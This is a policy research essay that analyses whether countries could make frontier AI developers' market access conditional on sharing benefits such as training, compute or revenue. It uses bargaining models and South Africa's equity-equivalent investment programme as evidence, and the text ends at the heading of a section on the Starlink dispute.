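# Conditional market access as a way to secure benefit sharing from frontier AI developers

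## Market-access conditions and what countries want from AI developers

Conditional market access means allowing a company to sell in a country, or to its government, only if the company does something for that country. Governments have long set such terms for makers of cars and fighter aircraft. Some researchers now ask whether countries could do the same with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only a few countries host such companies, but the others can buy their products.

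A government might let a developer sell its AI assistant in the country only if the developer pays to train 2,000 local engineers or reserves computing power for the country's universities. The developer can agree, make a smaller offer or leave. The question is when such a demand gets the country something valuable that it would not have got anyway, and when it ends in an empty promise or the country losing a supplier.

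No country has yet fully implemented a scheme that makes market access conditional on benefit sharing by frontier AI developers. One of the closest suggestions is in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, where Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) asked whether India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, could use the size of its market to demand benefits on its own terms. These might include access to the most advanced models and the means to develop such models locally. They raised this as a subject for research and did not specify what India would withhold from a developer that refused.

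### Conditions, taxes, subsidies and pledges

Several policies resemble conditional market access but work differently. The simplest way to tell them apart is by what a developer loses if it refuses the terms. Under a market-access condition, it loses its sales in that market.

Some governments charge a digital services tax, a levy on the local revenue of large digital firms. Unlike a firm negotiating market access, a firm that owes this tax cannot reduce it by training people or offer another benefit in its place.

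When a state attaches conditions to a subsidy, it pays for the benefits it secures. In September 2026 Brazil enacted Law 15.504, which suspends import duty and several federal taxes for companies that install data centres, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The suspension lasts five years, and in return the companies must use clean energy and reserve a quota of capacity for the Brazilian market, according to Correio do Povo's *Entenda o que muda com a lei que dá incentivos fiscais*. The bill that the lower house approved in February set the quota at no less than 10% of processing capacity, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Brazil Lower House Approves Bill on Tax Incentive for Data Processing Centers* (2026), and Queiroz (2026), in *Senado aprova Redata sem mudanças de mérito e projeto vai à sanção*, reported that the Senate made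 no substantive changes. A company that rejects these terms can pay the ordinary taxes and still sell to Brazilians.

A voluntary pledge is weaker still, because a firm that breaks it loses only some goodwill. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) combines a pledge with a bargain. It lists tests that include paid apprenticeships, training places and local investment. The Treasury encourages all data centres to meet them but requires this only of "strategic" data centres that want additional government help, and those that decline can still operate.

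In November 2026 the Russian government ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state (Udinmwen, 2026, *Russian private data center facilities face strict new rules following Putin orders*). This falls just outside the definition, because the firms were already in the country and had no offer to consider or smaller commitment to propose. The United States made export licences for the chipmaker Nvidia's shipments to China conditional on Nvidia handing over 25% of the sales revenue (EMARKETER, *Big Tech plans for fragility after Trump's first year tightens trade rules*). This meets the definition, although the seller's own government set the condition. It could do so because it can block the exports, and few buying countries have an equivalent power.

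### Why countries ask

Researchers call the wider aim international AI benefit sharing. The standard account is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It defines benefit sharing as efforts "to support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and identifies three motives behind calls for it.

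Benefit sharing could serve three goals. The first is inclusive economic growth, because without some intervention the gains from AI may go mainly to rich countries, and to owners of capital more than to workers. The second is technological self-determination, since most nations could come to rely on foreign systems whose development they barely influence. The third is geopolitical, since a state that hosts leading AI companies can share benefits to win allies, increase its companies' share of foreign markets or persuade other states to adopt safety standards.

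Buying countries mostly have the first two motives, and the developers' home governments mostly have the third. This difference affects who sets the terms. Dennis and colleagues mostly discuss conditions that the frontier state imposes, such as diplomatic support or compliance with safety rules in exchange for AI. They list coercion of recipients among the dangers of benefit sharing. Under conditional market access, the buying country sets the conditions instead.

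The first two motives can also conflict. A country that wants growth may accept cheap subscriptions to a foreign AI assistant and become more dependent on the company that runs it. Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, surveyed the "sovereignty" packages that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell to governments as a solution to dependence. These packages give a country more control over where data and models are hosted, but they often change how it relies on the vendor without ending that reliance.

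In December 2025, the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which describes benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer together with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The third limits what a country can reasonably ask for, since a developer could refuse to hand over the most capable models on safety grounds and would sometimes be right.

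The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which sets out proposals from a workshop held before India's AI summit of February 2026. One is a public AI infrastructure, with a first hub in India that would give partner countries computing credits and train their officials and developers. Others are patent pools like those that widened access to medicines, and coalitions of countries that share a need, such as cloud capacity. All of these are voluntary for states and firms, and none makes a developer's sales depend on joining. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but leave open how to secure that benefit. A market-access condition is one possible way, because it gives developers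 a commercial reason to share benefits.

### What the three demands cost and what they are worth

Most of what countries could ask for is training, computing power or money. A developer's promise to provide any of these beyond its ordinary sales is a benefit-sharing commitment. Its value to the country depends on additionality, the part of the promised benefit that would not have happened without the condition. A government gains nothing from a promise of something already planned. Developers and cloud companies already fund courses and give out credits to attract customers. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, which Dennis and colleagues cite as an example of companies building local talent.

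**Training** is the cheapest of the three to promise. The developer pays for teachers, course material and accounts on its own systems, and it may recover part of the cost because people who learn on one product often stay with it. The value to the country varies widely, since a developer can report both an afternoon on how to use a chatbot and a two-year programme for machine-learning engineers as training. Engineers are scarcer, and a country needs them to adapt AI to local uses and advise its government, but they are also the people most likely to leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only one-fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, and note that top researchers at leading companies can earn more than $1 million a year.

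Thailand has tried to deal with this in its rules for data centres. Its Board of Investment requires companies to fill at least half of management and specialist posts with Thais within three years, according to The Nation's *India's 20-year 0% data centre tax cut will not dent Thai investment*. Since February 2026, companies must also carry out plans for training Thai staff and supporting Thai suppliers before they receive any exemption from corporate income tax, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Ties Data Center Tax Breaks to Workforce and Supply Chain Development* (2026). This order is useful because the state withholds the exemption until the firm has delivered. But the reward is a tax break, so this too is a conditional subsidy.

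**Compute access** is the right to use a set amount of AI computing capacity, free, discounted or reserved. Brazil's quota, for example, reserves capacity for local buyers, who still pay for it. The cost of free credits to the developer depends on how busy its machines are. For example, a developer might promise credits with a list price of $10 million on a service that costs it 40 cents to run for every dollar charged. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, the promise costs the developer $4 million. If paying customers would have filled them, it costs $10 million in lost sales. A government that records the promise at list price may therefore overstate the developer's cost by a factor of two or more.

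Dennis and colleagues point out that computing power is worth little to a country whose people lack the skills and data to use it. They also treat cloud access as attractive because a provider can adjust or withdraw it as needs change, but the recipient has reason to worry about losing it. Reserved capacity is worth more when computing power is scarce. The World Bank describes the supply of computing infrastructure as highly concentrated among a handful of large technology firms and says poorer countries face barriers to obtaining it. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht distinguishes three kinds of deal: those that supply enough chips to do almost anything, including training new models, those that supply only enough to run models for particular uses, and those for software alone. A country seeking self-determination wants the first kind and would gain little from the third.

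Credits for using a finished model are a smaller request than raw computing power, and they may matter more to poor countries. At early 2025 prices, a month of moderate use of one leading model through its API cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues calculated was roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Because prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast, credits fixed in dollars buy more each year, and a promise to process a fixed quantity of text becomes cheaper for the developer to keep.

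**Revenue sharing** is the most expensive demand for the developer and the most flexible for the country, which can spend the money on anything from AI to roads. The developer pays a share of its sales whether or not it makes a profit. For a firm that keeps 10 cents of profit from each dollar of revenue, a 2% share takes a fifth of the profit, and for a firm running at a loss it deepens the loss. The French developer Mistral and officials in India have both proposed payments tied to AI revenue. A law that charges every seller the same percentage and accepts no substitute is effectively a tax. Revenue sharing becomes a market-access condition when permission to sell depends on a negotiated payment.

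Voluntary benefit sharing has a poor record. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI, which started as a non-profit, adopted a related structure in 2019 that capped investors' returns and sent the excess to the non-profit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to attract investors. Dennis and colleagues add that directors who give profits away may breach their legal duty to shareholders. This objection is much weaker when the payment is a condition of entering a market, because it is then a cost of doing business.

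### How a model reaches a country

A state can only attach a condition to something it can withhold, and developers can reach a country's market in several ways. People can use consumer apps such as ChatGPT on their phones. Businesses connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), sending requests over the internet and paying by volume. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google resell models alongside their other services. Governments buy directly, by contract. A developer or its partner may also build a data centre in the country and run models there.

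| Route | What the state can withhold | Where the lever is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Access to the website, app-store listing, local payments | A ban falls on the public, and some users will get round it |
| Programming interface | Approval for use in regulated sectors such as banking or health | Requests can cross the border inside other companies' software |
| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company's local licences and certification | The duty lands on the reseller, who may not be able to bind the developer |
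| Government contract | The contract itself | The lever is only as large as the state's budget |
| Local data centre | Land, permits, grid connection, tax relief | The developer may be able to serve the country from abroad |

Government contracts are the simplest of these to use. A ministry can require training or reserved capacity in a tender, usually without a new law, and it can turn down a bidder without cutting off anyone else. Blocking an app is much harsher, and a government that threatens it must be prepared for objections from the app's users. The scheme does not work for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer, so there is no continuing sale to refuse. However, the country can fall back on these models if a developer leaves.

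Most of the actual rules concern the last route, the data centre, although it is the least connected to the right to sell. Brazil, Thailand and Britain set terms for building data centres, but a developer that declines to build can often keep serving the same customers from another country, unless the law requires their data to stay in their own country. Hosting may bring a country little benefit. ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute in Kuala Lumpur, warned that Malaysia could end up subsidising foreign corporations' computing needs without a matching gain in local capacity to innovate. It also judged the country's moratorium on non-AI data centres unenforceable, because officials cannot tell what runs inside the buildings. For the same reason, it would be hard to check whether a promised share of computing power had reached local users.

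The developer's home government can also block this route. On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump said that US technology companies building AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax" (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). Trump gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his officials of the plan, so it may come to nothing. If the United States did impose the tax, a country demanding a local data centre would be asking an American firm to pay both governments.

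### Three older instruments

Nobody has tried the full scheme on frontier AI, so the evidence has to come from other arrangements. An equity-equivalent investment, best known from South Africa, is an approved local investment that a foreign firm makes instead of selling shares to local owners. An offset requires the seller in a large contract, most often for arms, to return part of the contract's value to the buying country as work, investment or technology. A local-content requirement sets a minimum local share of a product's inputs, value or staff. Thailand's staffing quota, which is tied to a tax break, is a mild example.

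Older market-access schemes, such as conditions on arms purchases and local-content rules for carmakers, are the nearest available evidence. Governments used them to ask foreign sellers for much the same things they might now ask of AI developers, and the schemes have run long enough to leave a record of what firms promised and delivered. Officials running them have also had to decide how much credit to give for a training course or a software licence, and what to do when a firm falls short. The lessons apply best to government contracts for AI and least well to consumer apps. An arms maker negotiates with one buyer over one very large order, and customs officers can stop a carmaker's goods at the port, but a developer selling to consumers through a website faces neither constraint.

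## What bargaining theory predicts

A developer that dislikes a country's terms can stop selling there, and a government that dislikes the developer's reply can bar it from the market. Each side's outside option is what it would have if the talks failed, and the side with the better outside option usually gets better terms. The standard way to quantify this is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which proposed that two equally strong parties will split the gains from a deal equally.

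### The bargain between one country and one developer

Suppose a developer earns a margin of M a year from selling in a country, where M is its local revenue minus the costs it would save by leaving. The country gains U a year, after paying ordinary prices, from using the developer's model rather than its next-best choice, such as a rival's model. The government asks for a yearly transfer, t.

With a deal, the developer keeps M − t and the country gets U + t. Without one, both get nothing, because M and U already measure gains over having no deal. The transfer moves money between the two without changing the total, M + U. If the parties split that total equally, then U + t = (M + U)/2, so:

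t = (M − U)/2

If M is $20 million and U is $12 million, the deal creates $32 million and each side should end up with $16 million. The country already gains $12 million from using the model, so the transfer t is $4 million. If U is $30 million instead, the deal creates $50 million and each side's half is $25 million. The country already gains $30 million, so t is minus $5 million. Read literally, this means the country would have to pay the developer to stay. In practice, the developer might raise its prices, and the government would have no leverage to ask for anything.

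Advocates of benefit sharing often argue that poorer countries deserve a share because advanced AI matters so much to them. That may strengthen their moral claim, but it weakens their bargaining position, because they have more to lose if the developer leaves.

The equal split is an assumption. If the country can claim a share b of the total, the transfer becomes bM − (1 − b)U. If b is three-quarters, even the dependent country in the second example would get $7.5 million. No country can get more than M, because the developer would leave rather than pay more.

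The formula also treats a country as a single person, although the government bargains and the public uses the model. A government that gave only 40% weight to its users' $30 million gain would bargain as if U were $12 million, and would get $4 million. Caring less about its users would get the government better terms, but the users would bear the loss if the talks failed.

Payment in kind can help a country that could get no cash. Suppose each dollar the developer spends is worth v dollars to the country. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so the developer spends (M − U/v)/2. If computing credits cost the developer 40 cents per dollar of list price and the country values them at list price, v is 2.5. With M at $20 million and U at $30 million, the country would get no cash, but the developer would spend $4 million to provide $10 million in credits. The true v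 is probably lower, since people who value credits at the full price might have bought them anyway. Still, the country has reason to ask for things that cost the developer little and are scarce in the country.

### What each side would lose

The margin in a developer's accounts is a poor guide to M, because the costs include developing new models as well as serving customers and so do not show how much the company earns on each sale. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 48% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and 58% in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. The examples below assume a margin of 40%, close to the 42% of revenue that Anthropic had left after these costs in the third quarter.

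The amount a developer would lose by leaving one country, M, depends on what it could do with the computing power it freed. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion it had committed to computing whether or not it uses the capacity. If the freed machines stood idle, Anthropic would save almost nothing by leaving, and M would be close to its entire local revenue. If other customers were waiting, Anthropic could sell them the capacity, and M would be close to zero.

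Anthropic told investors that future demand will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", which points to a low M. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Sacra, and a company paying extra for computing capacity loses little when a small market closes. OpenAI may be in a different position. It ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and behind its internal targets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). A developer whose growth has stalled has more reason to keep a market. A country's leverage can therefore change within months for reasons outside its control.

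Frontier AI is probably worth a lot to countries that cannot build it. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that companies using weaker models will lose to foreign competitors, that governments will struggle to process large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and that attackers will use near-leading models whichever models defenders have.

But U measures only how much better one developer's model is than the next-best choice. A country that loses one of three similar suppliers loses little. If all the American developers leave, because one rule drives them all out or their government stops exports, the country must fall back on open-weight models, which Leicht describes as usually a generation behind. A condition that applies to every developer is therefore safe only if the country's government is confident that at least one of them will accept it.

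### Rivals and open-weight models

A better rival or open-weight model lowers U, because the country has a better fallback. It also lowers M, because the developer must cut its prices or lose customers. The transfer grows only if U falls by more dollars than M.

In the dependent country, where M is $20 million and U is $30 million, a strong open-weight model might cut M to $14 million and U to $10 million, raising the transfer from zero to $2 million. In the country where U was only $12 million, the same model might cut M to $8 million and U to $6 million, reducing the transfer from $4 million to $1 million. Competition can thus raise the transfer to countries that have depended on one developer and lower it for those that already had good alternatives. If the models became perfect substitutes, M and U would both be zero, so a country would lose nothing if a developer left but could not demand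 a transfer either.

Recent evidence suggests that both numbers are falling for everyday work. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Customers can also use American hosting companies to run Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. No source here measures U for any country, so it is unclear which number is falling faster.

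A country can raise U directly by spending money on a better fallback. If the new fallback is worth $10 million more a year and M does not change, the transfer rises by $5 million, even if nobody ever uses the fallback. Leicht recommends software that lets a government swap one model for another, and suggests that European allies keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint reserve. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists hedging, or using AI from several countries, among four strategies for countries other than the US and China. Another, sharing sovereignty with other countries, would raise M, because a developer that refused would lose several markets at once.

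### Precedent cost

So far we have assumed that the developer cares only about one country. But other governments would notice a concession and might ask for the same. The precedent cost is what the developer loses from these further requests.

Suppose a country with local sales of S charges a levy at rate r, and the developer's margin is m. Its sales elsewhere are R, and a share q of them would become subject to the same levy if it accepted. Accepting costs r(S + qR) a year, and leaving costs the local margin, mS. The highest rate that the developer will accept is the one at which these are equal:

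r = mS/(S + qR)

With S at $50 million, m at 40% and R at $2 billion, the developer has $20 million to lose locally. If nobody copied the levy, it would accept a rate of up to 40%. If the levy spread to 5% of its other sales, the maximum rate would fall to $20 million divided by $150 million, or about 13%. If it spread to 25%, the maximum would be $20 million divided by $550 million, or about 3.6%, and the country would collect at most $1.8 million a year.

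These rates are the most that a country could get with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and an equal bargain yields less. If the levy spreads to 5% of other sales, each dollar conceded in the country costs the developer three dollars in total. The developer then bargains as if M were $6.7 million instead of $20 million. That is less than U in the first example, so the $4 million transfer disappears, as it would whenever the levy spread to more than about 1.7% of other sales.

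The result assumes that q includes only countries that would copy the levy because this developer accepted it, not those that would have charged it anyway. It also assumes that the developer would lose only its local margin by leaving. A developer would accept a higher levy if its departure strengthened a rival or worried customers elsewhere. The formula also uses only one year's sales. If the developer expected local sales to triple to $150 million while its other sales stayed flat, the ceiling at 5% copying would rise from 13% to 24%.

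Other countries' finance ministries can easily copy a flat percentage of revenue, but a confidential package of training and credits is harder to compare or imitate. Developers therefore have a reason to offer packages instead of rates, and a small country may get more by accepting one. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to check whether the developer delivered what it promised. How far a concession spreads also depends on whether countries support or undercut one another.

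### Which countries are large enough

The developer in the example had total sales of about $2 billion, far less than today's leaders. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About a third of its 2025 revenue, roughly $1.5 billion, came from outside the United States, according to *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the company's filing. Each foreign country accounted for only part of that third. The foreign share also limits the precedent cost, because a levy that spread to every other foreign market would still reach only about a third of Anthropic's sales.

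Anthropic's sales by country are not public, so the figures in the table are rough guesses. They are for a developer with OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion and a margin of 40%. I assume that a third of the developer's revenue comes from abroad, and that countries other than the United States and China contribute to that foreign revenue in proportion to their GDP.

| Buyer | Rough share of revenue | Local sales | Highest rate if 5% of other sales follow | Highest rate if 25% follow |
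|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10% | $5 billion | 28% | 12% |
| Japan, India or the United Kingdom | 2% each | $1 billion | 12% | 3% |
| Brazil | 1% | $500 million | 7% | 1.6% |
| South Africa | 0.2% | $100 million | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The table probably overstates the bargaining power of poorer countries, since richer ones are likely to spend a larger part of their income on AI. About 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Sacra, so a country's importance as a market depends heavily on its big companies. On these figures, the European Union is the only buyer that could set a high rate even if most others followed. Japan, India and the United Kingdom could ask for a few per cent. South Africa, acting alone, could hope for at most $1.5 million a year, and most African countries for less.

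India shows how far usage and revenue can diverge. It has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and the number has doubled since January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). OpenAI's India head gave no current total, but the company reported more than 100 million in February, according to 杨's *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users worldwide in August, according to Sacra, so India probably has well over a tenth of them.

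Few of those users bring in much money. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India for under $5 a month, then made it free for a year for people who signed up from that November. At $5 a month, a million subscribers would bring in $60 million a year, so India would need more than eight million subscribers to provide 1% of OpenAI's revenue. India's present M is therefore small for a country of its size. Its leverage comes mainly from what OpenAI hopes to earn there later, though the company's India head has said turning users into subscribers is a challenge.

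Google is in a different position because it sells much more than AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half from search, and the Gemini app has a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A government that could threaten Google's whole business would have far more to bargain with than one that could threaten only Gemini. But if it carried out the threat, its people would also lose search and Google's other services, so U would rise too.

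### Whether each side would carry out its threat

The formula assumes that both sides would really walk away. Suppose the developer refuses the condition but offers to keep selling as usual. The government must then choose between keeping the gain U and giving it up to punish the refusal. In the first example, excluding the developer for a year costs the country $12 million, which would take three years of $4 million transfers to recover. In the second, it costs the country $30 million and the developer only $20 million, so the developer has good reason to doubt the threat.

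The developer's size also affects the bargain. OpenAI takes in $20 million about every three and a half hours. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two parties take turns making offers, the one that loses less by waiting gets the larger share. A company with dozens of other markets can usually wait longer than a minister whose voters have lost a service they use every day. Excluding the developer hurts the country even more if the developer's home government responds with tariffs.

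A government can make its threat more believable by threatening less, for example by refusing a single contract that a rival could fulfill, but the possible transfer is then small. A law that bars any seller without an approved plan also helps, because officials cannot give way under pressure. A government that expects to negotiate with several developers may accept a loss with one to convince the others that it will carry out its threats.

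The developer's threat to leave is most believable in small markets, where it has little profit to lose and refusing a country's conditions protects its terms everywhere else. The threat is less believable in a country such as India, where OpenAI has spent money on free subscriptions and will recover it only if it stays.

These positions can reverse once a company has invested. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, which became known as the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand generous terms before it invests, because the country wants the mine and the company can go elsewhere. Once it has built the mine, it cannot take its investment elsewhere, so the government can raise taxes or renegotiate.

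A developer that sells over the internet has few local assets that a government could seize. Meanwhile, the country's own investment grows as companies build their software around the model and workers get used to it, so switching becomes harder and U rises. M rises too as sales grow, but the developer can still leave without abandoning a large fixed asset such as a mine. The obsolescing bargain may therefore be reversed for AI services, with the country's best chance to set terms coming before its people and companies depend on the product. A government that waits until usage is high will have a larger market to offer, but it will also lose more if the developer leaves.

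Data centres partly restore Vernon's pattern, though the company with the fixed investment is often not the AI developer. OpenAI has arranged for 100 megawatts of capacity in India, expandable to one gigawatt, with HyperVault, the data-centre business of the Indian company TCS, according to 杨. If OpenAI left, HyperVault would keep the buildings but lose a customer. OpenAI's own loss would depend on how much it had promised to pay regardless of use.

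Cloud companies that resell models have more to lose in many countries than the developers do, because they own data centres there. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网. A government may therefore have more leverage over these companies than over Anthropic, although the resellers can only promise what they control.

### Who pays a levy

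When a government sets a levy on a developer, its own citizens may pay part of it. Suppose a service sells for $100 and costs $60 to supply. If the seller has no close rivals and demand falls steadily as the price rises, a 10% levy would lead the seller to raise the price to about $103, and sales would fall by about 8%. Users would pay roughly a third of the levy, which would be about $10 per sale, and the developer would pay the rest.

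How sellers and users split the levy depends on competition. If several sellers charge prices close to their costs and all owe the levy, they must pass it on in full or lose money. A service that cost $100 would then cost about $111. If only one of them owes the levy, it cannot raise its price without losing customers, so it pays the whole levy itself or leaves the market. A levy that treats all sellers alike is easier to defend as fair, but users are likely to pay more of it.

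Passing the levy on to users also raises the ceiling set by precedent cost. If users everywhere paid half of the levy and bought as much as before, the developer in the earlier example would accept a rate of up to about 27% instead of 13%. The country would collect twice as much, but the developer would contribute no more. The extra money would come from the country's own users, and the government could have raised it with an ordinary sales tax.

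Fixed commitments avoid part of this problem. If a developer must train 2,000 engineers regardless of how much it sells, the cost does not rise with each sale, so the developer has no direct reason to raise its price. It might still recover the cost less visibly, for example by tightening usage limits or delaying the release of its newest model. A requirement to provide training or computing power can also secure benefits for a country where most people use AI for free, whereas a levy on subscription revenue would collect nothing from those users.

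## South Africa's equity-equivalent programme

Since 2007 South Africa has let foreign firms that refuse to sell shares to local owners pay for training, research and small-business support instead. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Samsung have agreed to do so, and their programmes show what large technology companies will accept and how much of the benefit reaches people. SpaceX wants the same option for its satellite internet service, Starlink. But Starlink needs a telecoms licence, and the regulator says the law does not allow the substitution.

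### Why firms want ownership points

Under apartheid, the state kept the black majority from owning most kinds of business. The Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act of 2003 is meant to reverse this by scoring companies. On the technology sector's scorecard, a large firm can earn 130 points before bonuses, according to IT-Online. Black ownership counts for 25 of them, and the rest come from criteria such as having black managers, providing training and buying from black-owned suppliers. The total determines the company's level, from one (the highest) to eight.

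A company with a poor level can still sell in South Africa, but it will struggle to win government contracts. Private customers also have a reason to avoid it, since they earn points of their own by buying from well-rated suppliers. A firm that ignores the scheme therefore risks losing some of its sales to the state and to large companies.

Companies normally earn ownership points by selling shares to black South Africans. Many multinationals insist on owning their foreign subsidiaries outright, but they can earn the same 25 points through an approved equity-equivalent investment. TechCentral reported that Microsoft's first programme looked likely to lift it from level four to level two.

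### How the rules work

Only a multinational with a worldwide practice of not selling local stakes can apply to the programme. In April 2026 the ICT Sector Council, the statutory body that oversees empowerment in the technology sector, updated its framework for applications. The firm's global head must now confirm this practice in an affidavit, and in some cases independent auditors must confirm it too, according to *ICT sector council publishes updated EEIP framework* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

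Under the general rules, a firm must contribute either 25% of the value of its South African operations or 4% of its local revenue each year. The Department of Trade, Industry and Competition (DTIC), which runs the scheme, kept both figures in *Statement 103* (2026), a draft revision it published for comment in January. Technology firms face a stricter requirement of 30% of value or 4% of revenue, which the council repeated in its April framework, according to TechCentral.

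Suppose a technology firm has local revenue of R500 million a year and South African operations worth R1 billion. It could contribute R300 million under the first measure, or R20 million a year under the second, totalling R200 million over ten years. If its operations were worth R100 million, the first measure would require only R30 million, so a firm with large sales and few local assets can satisfy the rules cheaply.

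DTIC's draft lets firms contribute less than the full target, but at least 40% of it. Under its formula for a single payment, points are proportional to the amount paid, so a firm that paid half the target would earn 12.5 points. A contribution of more than R100 million can cover up to ten years, and one of less than R50 million can cover up to three.

The money must go to small businesses and suppliers, research and development, scarce skills, or a fund for black-owned businesses. If the beneficiaries are individuals, at least 75% of them must be black. Administration fees cannot exceed 15%. In a 2022 presentation to Parliament, *Equity Equivalent Investment Programme (EEIP)*, the trade department added that a programme must not displace the firm's other empowerment work, which is a modest test of additionality.

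A technology firm applies to the council, which makes a recommendation. The communications department reviews it, and the trade department decides. In December 2025 the council rejected Dell's application to renew its programme for another ten years. Two months later, however, Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, recommended that the trade department approve it, according to ITWeb's *Malatsi throws weight behind Dell’s EEIP application* (2026).

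### What the technology firms promised and delivered

The table combines the trade department's 2022 list with Microsoft's later deal, which Mawson (2026) described in *Telecoms transformation fight puts billions on ice*.

| Company | Approved | Promised sum | Term | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 2007 | R93.2 million | 6.5 years | Scarce skills |
| Microsoft | 2011, 2020 and 2024 | R500 million, R208 million and R1.32 billion | 6, 3 and 10 years | Small-business development (first two programmes) |
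| IBM | 2015 | R700 million | 10 years | Small businesses and suppliers, scarce skills, research |
| Dell | 2015 | R121 million | 10 years | Small businesses, scarce skills |
| Samsung | 2019 | R280 million | 10 years | Small businesses, black industrialists, research |
| Amazon | 2019 | R365 million | 10 years | Black-owned small businesses |

These promises total about R3.6 billion, or roughly $200 million at R18 to the dollar. Recorded results are much smaller, though the fullest official account dates from February 2022, when several programmes had years left to run.

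IBM was then nearly seven years into its programme. It had funded 72 bursaries, and 43 of the students had graduated. The department could confirm that 25 of those graduates had jobs. IBM also claimed 86 new jobs, including those of interns and scientists. Dell's programme had placed 95 students in work. Samsung's had produced 18 graduates from a research course and funded two electronic-waste businesses.

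Amazon planned to develop 47 black-owned technology firms. It had supported 13, and together they and Amazon had created 36 jobs. The programme prepares these firms to move up the tiers of Amazon's partner network, so Amazon also gains trained businesses that work with its cloud.

Only promises are on record for HP's programme and for Microsoft's 2024 deal, the largest by a single company. The department listed 400 beneficiaries of App Factory, a software training scheme under Microsoft's earlier programmes, but that number may be a target because it appears in a column describing each programme's focus.

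The department counted 22 multinationals across all sectors, more than R8 billion in investment and more than 2,000 direct and indirect jobs. But R6 billion of the investment was a fund that seven carmakers had agreed to only in 2021 and that had so far approved investments of R82 million.

Later totals are harder to interpret. Mawson reported that a 2024 study by the department put the number of jobs "created and induced" between 2015 and 2023 at 12,464. Induced jobs are those economists attribute to the extra spending a programme sets off, so this is an estimate, not a headcount. Mawson also cited departmental figures showing that multinationals had invested at least R12.8 billion by the end of 2025. That total probably counts promises, because the sums on the 2022 list already add up to R10.1 billion, and Microsoft's later deal brings them to R11.4 billion.

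The department has an incentive to count this way because one of its performance targets was to sign R800 million of equity-equivalent agreements, which officials can do before anyone has received any training. The department signed about R3 billion, according to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group.

Checks on delivery have been weak. Sibongile Thulo, who chairs the sector council, told Parliament in October 2025 that no multinational had given the council verified data on whether its contribution matched the 30% stake it replaced (Mzekandaba, 2025, *Despite BEE, ICT sector hasn’t transformed, Parliament hears*). Until recently the firms had reported only to the trade department. Thulo also said nobody had checked during the ten-year terms whether a firm's profits had grown, which could change what it owed. The council had received three applications in a year, though the sector probably has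 more than 50 multinationals.

Members of the parliamentary committee partly blamed a shortage of money. The communications department had not paid its share of the council's budget beyond some initial funding, according to the Parliament of South Africa. Nomvuyiso Batyi, who heads a telecoms industry association, told TechCentral in December 2025 that she had never seen the annual report the council is supposed to produce on these programmes. The April 2026 framework provides for continuous monitoring, but it is too new to have a record. The public figures do not show whether firms failed to deliver or just failed to report.

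### The Starlink dispute

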